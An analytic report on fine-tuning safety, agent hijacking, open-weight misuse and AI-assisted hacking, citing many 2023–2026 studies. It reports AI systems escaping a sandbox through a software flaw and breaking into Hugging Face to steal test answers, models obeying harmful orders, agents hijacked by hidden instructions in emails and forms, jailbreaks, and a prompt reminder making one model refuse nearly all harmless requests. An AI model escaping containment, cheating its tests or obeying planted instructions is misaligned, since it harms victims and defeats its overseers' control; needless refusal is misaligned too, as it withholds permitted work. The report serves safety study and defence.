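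A task-specific model's most durable advantage is probably knowledge that outsiders lack. *Small but mighty* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises a Financial Times argument that newer general-purpose models often overtake models built for a whole profession, while fine-tuning for a single firm may hold its value longer. This is plausible because the next general-purpose model will cover more insurance law but will still lack information about how a particular insurer's staff treat late claims. Some of that information fits in a prompt, though, so the insurer should try prompting before fine-tuning.

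For the insurer, I expect a small untuned model with good instructions to be worth testing first, followed by a LoRA adapter if that model sends too many claims to the wrong queue. The labelled claims will remain useful after either model is replaced, because the insurer can use them to test each new general-purpose model in an afternoon and to retrain its own model from a better base.

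## Is a company's own task-specific model safer than a general-purpose one it rents?

A company's own model is safer mainly when it is small, has few tools and can return only a few kinds of answer. Much of that safety comes from the software around the model, and a company can put the same limits on a model it rents. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even if every training example is harmless, and a company avoids that risk by renting a model and leaving it unmodified.

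### Why a narrow model might be safer

A small model that an insurer uses to sort claims has few dangerous abilities. An intruder who takes it over gains only a weak model that anyone could have downloaded. If the insurer rents a leading closed model instead, the intruder could use the insurer's account to get help from a much stronger model until someone notices.

The sorter is also limited to putting each claim in one of four queues. It can't pay anyone, so the worst that a hidden instruction in a claim form can do is put the claim in the wrong queue, though that would be expensive if the queue were "pay at once". With only four possible answers, the insurer can count every kind of error on its old claims. It couldn't do this for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody could list everything people might ask it.

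The argument about abilities fails for a large specialist model such as Harvey's Tenet. Tenet is a version of Kimi K3 fine-tuned with LoRA, which left the 2.8 trillion original weights in place, so it probably kept most of Kimi K3's general abilities, including any dangerous ones.

A company can also limit the actions and answers of a general-purpose model. The insurer's software can accept the four queue names and discard any other output, whichever model produced it. Owning the weights helps with testing in one way, because a test result stays valid until the insurer itself changes the model.

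### How harmless training weakens refusals

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's API) and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score.

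| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning weakened the closed model's safety more than the open-weight model's, so a company that fine-tunes a rented model through an API faces the same problem. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and with 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent.

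In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) later found larger effects from less data. They fine-tuned models that had refused nearly every harmful request. After only 100 harmless examples, some of the models answered up to 85.7 per cent of such requests. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10 per cent, far less than the drop in refusals.

To see why, Guo and colleagues looked inside the network at the moment when it starts its answer. At each layer they calculated a margin:

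m = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

In the safety-trained model, m becomes positive near the last layers and the model refuses. After the harmless training, the refusal score still rises from layer to layer, but the compliance score rises earlier and ends up higher, so m stays negative. The model still represents the request as one to refuse, but the last layers no longer turn that into a refusal. This explains why the damage is easy to undo. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The model that Guo and colleagues examined most closely was safety-trained on a dataset called Align-10k. That dataset is presumably much smaller than what a commercial developer uses, so the model's refusals may have been unusually fragile.

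The content of the training data seems to affect safety more than the training itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that training two small models on Alpaca or Dolly made them more harmful in every case. But when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, its harmfulness stayed much lower. Unlike a company's claims records, Alpaca and Dolly also teach a model to answer any request.

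That may be why results on narrower tasks look better. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and yes/no questions. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the fifth pass, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before training. Both models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as at the start.

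This is reassuring, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's refusals weakened substantially after training on the same mathematics problems that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used with that model. The two studies trained and tested the model differently, and those differences evidently can determine the result. A company therefore can't predict from published studies whether its own fine-tuning will do harm.

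### When bad examples spread beyond their subject

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. The models learned to do this, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in the closed GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

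Control models trained on secure code showed no such change, so training on code was not itself the cause. The change also didn't appear when the insecure code was given an educational purpose, such as a security class, so the flaws alone don't explain it. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to insert vulnerabilities into users' code without warning them learns something general about how to treat users.

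Other researchers have since produced the same effect with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models that had become misaligned through narrow training in medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 questions outside its subject, each one eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the finance model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent. Most answers were not misaligned, which makes the problem easy to miss. If the answers were independent, a tester who asked the medical model five such questions would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing no misaligned answers (0.732⁵ = 0.21).

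Researchers made these models misaligned on purpose, and ordinary company data should rarely have the same effect. Accidental misalignment would most likely come from records of bad conduct. If the insurer trained a model to write letters, and its archive included letters that misled policyholders about their rights, the model might learn to mislead people as well as to follow the insurer's house style. A sorting model trained only to output queue names is probably at less risk. In both cases, someone should check what behavior the model could learn from the examples, as well as whether they are accurate.

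### Seventy-two models in a simulated hospital room

Closed models mostly do better than open ones in comparisons of how models respond to harmful orders. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models by having each control a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The robot had 11 skills, such as moving somewhere or picking something up. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or show a patient's records on the room's television, and could either issue commands to the robot or refuse. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

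The median violation rate was 23.7 per cent for the 26 closed models and 72.8 per cent for the 46 open-weight ones. Models generally refused instructions to steal or destroy things more reliably than harmful instructions that sounded like routine care, such as changing the settings on a device. This is bad for a company because harmful requests in an office will usually sound routine too.

Medical training made no consistent difference to safety. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they came from, and the medical version was safer in seven of the 14 pairs. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference well within the range expected by chance. The UltraMedical models were safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its base model at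 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Medical knowledge evidently doesn't make a model more likely to refuse an unethical medical order, but careful training can keep the model from becoming less safe.

A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate among the 17 worst models only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. It also made the small MedGemma almost useless, raising its refusals of harmless instructions from 7.0 to 96.3 per cent.

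The patients were simulated, and models from the GPT family wrote most of the instructions and judged all the responses. Using GPT models this way could have favoured some models over others, but the gap between models is too large for such a bias to explain much of it. The gap creates an awkward choice for hospitals, because privacy rules often push them towards models they can run themselves, and those were the models most likely to obey a harmful order.

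### Agents under attack

The hospital study tested plain orders. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against much more elaborate attacks in simulated versions of more than 50 common services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In the hijacking tests, someone else attacks an honest user's agent through, for example, an email or a tool description. In the misuse tests, the user is the attacker. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, a security company that stands to gain from alarming results.

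| Model | Agent software | Ordinary tasks completed | Hijacking succeeded | Misuse succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | OpenAI Agents SDK | 36.2% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 80.5% | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 85.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 78.5% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 86.3% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | OpenClaw | 83.3% | 41.7% | 59.6% |
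| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 80.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 87.0% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss-120b complied with most hijacking attacks but often failed to complete them. An attack counts as a success only if the agent carries out the attacker's whole plan, and gpt-oss-120b finished only 36.2 per cent of its ordinary tasks. Its lower attack success rate than OpenAI's closed models in the same software therefore doesn't show that it resists hijacking better.

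The results by field partly support this. On telecoms tasks, gpt-oss-120b was nearly as capable as GPT-5.4, completing 65.0 per cent against 71.8, and attackers hijacked it far more often, in 53.1 per cent of tests against 20.8. On office workflow tasks, however, it completed 56.8 per cent, so weakness can't fully explain why attackers hijacked it in only 7.2 per cent of tests, compared with 50.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. A company shouldn't rely on an agent being too weak to do damage, since that protection disappears once someone improves the agent.

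The agent software also matters a great deal. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw cut successful misuse from 58.8 to 38.6 per cent, with hardly any loss of ordinary ability. That comparison probably overstates OpenClaw's advantage, because Chen and colleagues had refined the attacks until they worked against an earlier GPT model running in OpenAI's software. But some of the difference comes from when the agent refuses. In OpenAI's and Google's software, an agent often refuses only after carrying out a harmful action, apparently because the software sends several tool commands at once. OpenClaw and Claude Code send them one at a time, which gives the model a chance to stop.

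CAISI got a better result for an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. It ran the model as an office assistant with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid instructions in each. The attacker had four different goals. From 31 publicly known attacks, CAISI picked the one that worked best against each model in each situation, then tried it on new cases. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks aimed at each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This harder test covered only one attacker goal and one place to hide the malicious instructions, so the ranking is less certain than the result against public attacks. For the insurer, GLM-5.2 looks like a sensible base for an agent that reads claim forms, provided that a policyholder with patience and the right software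 can't gain much by hijacking it. CAISI tested the model as Z.ai released it, and a fine-tuned version might not resist attacks as well.

### Is openness the cause?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers. Closed models could still be safer because they are newer or larger, because their developers put more work into safety training, or because they run behind a filter.

Nakao and Takemoto estimated how age and size each affected the violation rates of 45 open-weight models, holding the other fixed. The average rate was 69.2 per cent. It was 13.0 percentage points lower for a model one standard deviation newer than average, and 10.5 points lower for a model one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale). An open-weight model two standard deviations above average in both would therefore have a rate of about 22 per cent (69.2 − 2 × 13.0 − 2 × 10.5), close to the closed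 models' median. Few models are that new and that large, so this estimate is at the edge of the data, but it suggests that many of the open-weight models did badly because they were small or old. Age hurts closed models too. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3 per cent.

Age doesn't explain everything, because closed models were safer than open-weight ones released at about the same time. Size may explain much of the rest, but closed developers don't publish their models' sizes, so outsiders can't check. Comparing models from one company at least holds the developer constant. Google's closed Gemini models averaged 28.0 per cent and its open-weight Gemma models 64.4 per cent. The Gemma models are small enough to run on modest hardware, and Google may also have trained them differently.

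Filters probably account for some of the closed models' advantage too. CAISI ran its hijacking tests on the American models with the developers' system-level safeguards on, as customers get them, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its service.

Closed models differed widely in the agent results. Attackers hijacked Gemini 3 Pro three times as often as GPT-5.5, and more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that picks a model only because it is closed could end up with one of the easiest to hijack. The insurer would do better to compare specific models in the software it plans to use and prefer recent ones. If it wants a very small model to save money, it should expect weaker refusals and give that model less to do.

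### What to test again after fine-tuning

The simplest way to check a fine-tuned model is to give it and its base model the same requests and compare the answers. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) offers a design that a company could copy. It uses 420 harmful requests to find any that the model has stopped refusing, and 350 harmless ones to find any that it has started refusing. It also repeats the fine-tuning five times, with a fresh sample of the data each time.

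Repetition matters because chance affects the result. Fraser and colleagues trained a model repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. One version complied with 73 per cent of unsafe requests and another with 82 per cent. A company that can't afford five training runs should at least test the exact version it plans to use several times. The number of requests matters too, because a model that answers none of the 420 harmful ones could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.7 per cent (about 3 ÷ 420, at 95 per cent confidence).

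A person also has to read a sample of the answers. Companies usually have another model judge them, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the judge can be badly wrong about task-specific models. Some of the models they tested had learned to reply with a single letter and did so even to dangerous questions. The judge marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe. An insurer's sorting model might likewise answer a question about poisons with "assign an adjuster", which is useless but harmless.

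Plainly worded requests are not enough to test whether a model is safe. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a medical version of Llama 2 that refused all 100 harmful requests, but an automated attack got past it 31 per cent of the time. They also had to write their own tests for law and finance because few existed. An insurer would need test questions about its own business, such as how to word a false injury claim or how to turn down claimants from one neighbourhood.

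If the model fails, the company may not have to start again. Chhabra and colleagues took the average difference between the base model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests, which gives a direction r associated with refusing. They then strengthened that direction in the fine-tuned model's weights. In its simplest form the change to a table of weights W is

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

where α is a small number that sets the strength. This needs no further training, and in the medical model it cut the attack's success rate from 31 to 4 per cent. They tried the method only on models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 9 billion parameters, so a company would have to repeat its tests after the repair as well.

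A company should test whether an agent can be hijacked, using the agent's real tools and the kind of material it will read, and repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool or changes the agent software. If the company has built several models on one base, it should also try any attack that works on one against the others. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a shared base can make all the models built on it fail together.

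The insurer's sorter needs far fewer of these tests. As long as the software accepts only four queue names, harmful text can't reach anyone, even if the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The tests worth repeating check the model's accuracy and whether someone can write text into a claim form that gets it sorted into the "pay at once" queue. The insurer should run the full set before using the same model to write to policyholders.

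## Does wide access to capable models increase misuse?

Wide access probably does increase misuse, most clearly in hacking, where criminals are using open-weight models to run familiar attacks faster and more cheaply. Nobody has measured how much harm this adds. Criminals can also buy illegally resold access to closed models, and some would if open weights disappeared. Wide access also helps defenders. In July 2026, a company used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after closed models blocked its requests.

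### Marginal risk as a test

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model is the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. If a criminal uses the model to write phishing emails to the insurer's staff, the release adds harm only if the emails are better, cheaper or more numerous than the ones the criminal would have sent anyway, and only if they get past the spam filter and fool somebody.

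Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating how much wide access to capable models increases misuse. The table shows how they applied the steps to two kinds of misuse in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People target someone they know or a public figure |
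| 2. Existing risk | Free tools already automate much of the search | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already do this |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | Websites can remove known images |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Much easier for non-experts, with documented victims |
| 5. Ease of defending | Good, because the same models help defenders | Poor, because many image models run on a phone |
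| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools than attackers, and use them | Models already released will stay in use |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, so those six could not establish on their own that open models had increased the risk. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, Hugging Face or the Open Source Initiative, which publish or promote open models, but the result for images suggests that the test isn't just a way to justify open release.

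The answer depends on what the open-weight model is compared with. It may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, but much less compared with a closed model whose filters criminals can get around. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. They also acknowledge that this comparison doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

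### Small additions can add up

A developer will usually compare a new model with the best open-weight model already available. Each release can then look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. If Rₙ is the risk after release n, the marginal risk of that release is Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, and the marginal risks of N releases add up to

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R_N − R_N₋₁) = R_N − R₀

No single term has to be large for the sum to be large.

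ExploitBench gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. It measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' model-testing units, gives scores of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32 per cent for Kimi K3, whose weights came out about six weeks later. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Six more eight-point gains would take open-weight models past that average, and each developer could truthfully say that it had added only that much.

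Comparing each release only with the latest available model can miss risk that builds up over many releases. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. But a fixed baseline can make holding back a model seem more useful than it is. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, holding back the next one achieves little, however much total risk has grown. Defences can also improve between releases, so risk may fall even as models get better. The latest model is the right comparison for a developer deciding about one release, while the fixed date is more useful for a government deciding how much to spend on defence.

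### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) addressed this question in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or defeating weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, and eight would normally need someone with at least ten years in the field.

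AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
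| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

AISI sums up its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, and that model was not the best of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

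The lag could easily grow again. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but Epoch used a different method, so comparing the two estimates can't show that the lag widened over the summer.

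Open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full 100-million-token attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run V4-Pro about 71 times, but the extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same point every time, and V4-Pro did not get far. The price difference is more meaningful on tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, which cost $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with V4-Pro.

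### Kimi K3 completes an attack

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four commercially available closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

The averages don't show what share of the work each model finished, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. One success in ten runs also gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, someone who could keep trying would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 90 per cent chance in 22.

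K3 was much weaker at building advanced exploits. It did not reach ExploitBench's highest level, where an attacker can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models reached it in 20 tasks on average. K3 could presumably still complete the network attack because the simulated company's weaknesses were easier to exploit than Chrome's, as is true of many real companies.

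The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern in its own tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025, and closed models first solved some of it in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which involves finding new flaws in real software. It made progress but never turned a finding into a working attack.

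If The Decoder is right that distillation explains K3's uneven abilities, safeguards on closed models also delay hacking ability in open-weight models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of such hacking in its training data.

### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones has no security staff and no software to block attacks. There is also no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure the test can be completed. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", and to cases where somebody directs K3 and gives it initial access. The result is decent evidence of danger to a small firm with old software and nobody responsible for security, but poor evidence of danger to a bank.

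An attacker in the simulation can retry without consequence, but at a real company the first few failures might lead someone to fix the vulnerability. A criminal, however, can try a hundred companies once each instead of one company ten times, which spreads the alarms across companies and finds the worst-defended ones.

The tests may also underestimate what attackers can do. AISI did not try to improve the open-weight models' performance with special tools or instructions, and it thinks doing so would have raised their best scores slightly. A human hacker could take over at the step where the model gets stuck.

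### How often do the models refuse?

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests with a clearly harmful purpose that CAISI gave it. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreak also often made the model's answers less detailed.

The same model refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no bad intent. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. This is a hard problem for any developer because security staff also build exploits to test their own systems, and an attacker who leaves out the motive will look like one of them.

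*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, measured how a user's stated motive affects whether models help with terrorism. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent single-message requests for such help to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models assisted with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent when the sender of the same request claimed to be a researcher.

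The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, refused none of its hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed one, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are also closed. Their developers can fix the jailbreaks, whereas anyone with GLM-5.2's weights can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its own results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

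Refusals may also shorten the practical capability lag for ordinary criminals to less than 4 months, or remove it. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the developers' filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal has to choose between an open-weight model that scores 32 per cent and a closed one that scores 76 per cent. The closed model's developer may block the work and report the account, so the weaker model may be more useful to that person.

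### What happened in autumn 2026

Attacks of this kind have since become common. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs that let a model plan and carry out an intrusion step by step. Security professionals originally built these programs to test systems with the owner's permission. The NCSC said that attacks combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" have become faster, more persistent and cheaper (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

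Officials said a program called Artex was getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has counted 10,848 services running Artex and similar programs. Some of those services presumably belong to legitimate testers.

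The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses used in the attacks were novel and that the tools did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. The tools look for such things as leaked passwords and badly configured servers. They can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Capable models can increase total harm even if they don't let attackers do anything new, because harm also depends on the number of attacks. If an intrusion that used to take a skilled person a week takes a model an afternoon, the same criminals can attack many more organisations, including small ones that weren't worth the trouble before. Someone who applied Kapoor and colleagues' test too literally might overlook these extra attacks and conclude that the marginal risk is zero.

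One attack that Johnson describes shows that a human attacker may have to do little work. The attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's systems handled database queries. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who described the case, said the attacker had not told the model which services to target or how to look for them.

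### How much of this harm comes from open weights?

There is now good evidence that open-weight models contribute to misuse. Loui said that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Even an easily available model like DeepSeek, Loui said, could become a powerful hacking tool with the right software around it, and DeepSeek's safeguards "are easy to overcome". CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but its account is consistent with the NCSC's. Kapoor and colleagues' finding that no criminals were known to have succeeded with open models is therefore out of date.

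The NCSC mentions open models and illegal resellers together but gives no figure for either one's share of misuse. The resellers matter because they give criminals access to closed models too. Underground markets also sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

The marginal risk of open-weight models is the harm that would not have happened without them, so even a complete count of attacks that used them would not measure it. Suppose there were 100 such attacks a month, and the people behind 60 of them would otherwise have bought resold access to closed models and done as much damage. Only the other 40 attacks would be attributable to open weights. The 60 is invented, and nobody has a real figure. That number would probably fall if closed developers got better at finding resold accounts, because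 the attackers would have fewer good alternatives.

The available records could overstate the role of either open or closed models in misuse. A victim sees the commands that reach its servers but usually not the model that wrote them. The developer of a closed model can find misuse in its own logs and publish it, whereas only the user has a record of how a self-hosted model was used. Known cases may therefore overstate the role of closed models. But a security company that finds a copy of DeepSeek on an attacker's server may never learn that the attacker used a closed model for the hardest steps.

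There isn't yet a clear measure of the overall rise either. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That year ended just before the rise the NCSC reported in November, so researchers can use it as a baseline, and next year's figures will allow the first real comparison. Those figures still won't distinguish attacks using open models from attacks using closed ones unless investigators start recording which model an attacker used, where they can find out.

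### Terrorism and biological weapons

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The total doesn't show that AI made the attacks possible, and *Guardrails Under Test* doesn't separate cases involving open models from those involving closed ones.

In the organisation's own tests, whether a model was open-weight did not determine how safe it was. Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. But two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed helped with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. The developer determines how a model behaves at release, but whether it can later be made this unsafe depends largely on who holds the weights.

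Sceptics reply that terrorists have always preferred cheap and simple tools, and that AI makes them more efficient more than it gives them new abilities. *Guardrails Under Test* largely accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is cheap, easy to use and invisible to any company that might report its use. This applies more to small models than to Kimi K3, which needs far more memory than a home computer has. Someone would have to host a stripped K3 for others, and the police could find that host more easily than someone running a small model on a laptop.

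There is more evidence on whether models will answer questions relevant to biological weapons than on whether the answers work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only compliance and detail, so a confident wrong answer would count the same as a correct one. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for a biological attack, and noted that information may not be the main obstacle. The models in those studies are now very old. A useful new study would give beginners real but harmless laboratory work, let half of them use an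 open-weight model with its refusals removed and half use only the web, and compare how far they got. The case for caution rests less on proof that models help attackers than on the harm an attack could do. A government can respond to a rise in hacking after it starts, but a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, and nobody could recall the weights afterwards.

### Hugging Face and the locked-out defenders

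In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent got in through a malicious dataset, which made the company's machines run the agent's code. The agent then collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events.

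Hugging Face first tried closed models from commercial providers, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept the logs and the stolen credentials in them inside the company, and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

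At that point Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, and thought it might be a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could build exploits, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched programs for them. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to the unreleased model.

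The case is evidence that keeping weights private is not enough. The attacker's weights had never left OpenAI, but the developer still lost control of what the model did. The case also shows how hard it is to trace an attack to a type of model. Hugging Face had the full log and expert staff, but neither of its two guesses was right.

Hugging Face's difficulty also contradicts an assumption by Kapoor and colleagues that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers have. The attacker had one of the strongest models in existence with its safeguards reduced, while Hugging Face could not use the closed models it had paid for. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it has an interest in promoting them, but it did not use the incident to argue against safeguards on closed ones. It advised companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before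 they need it.

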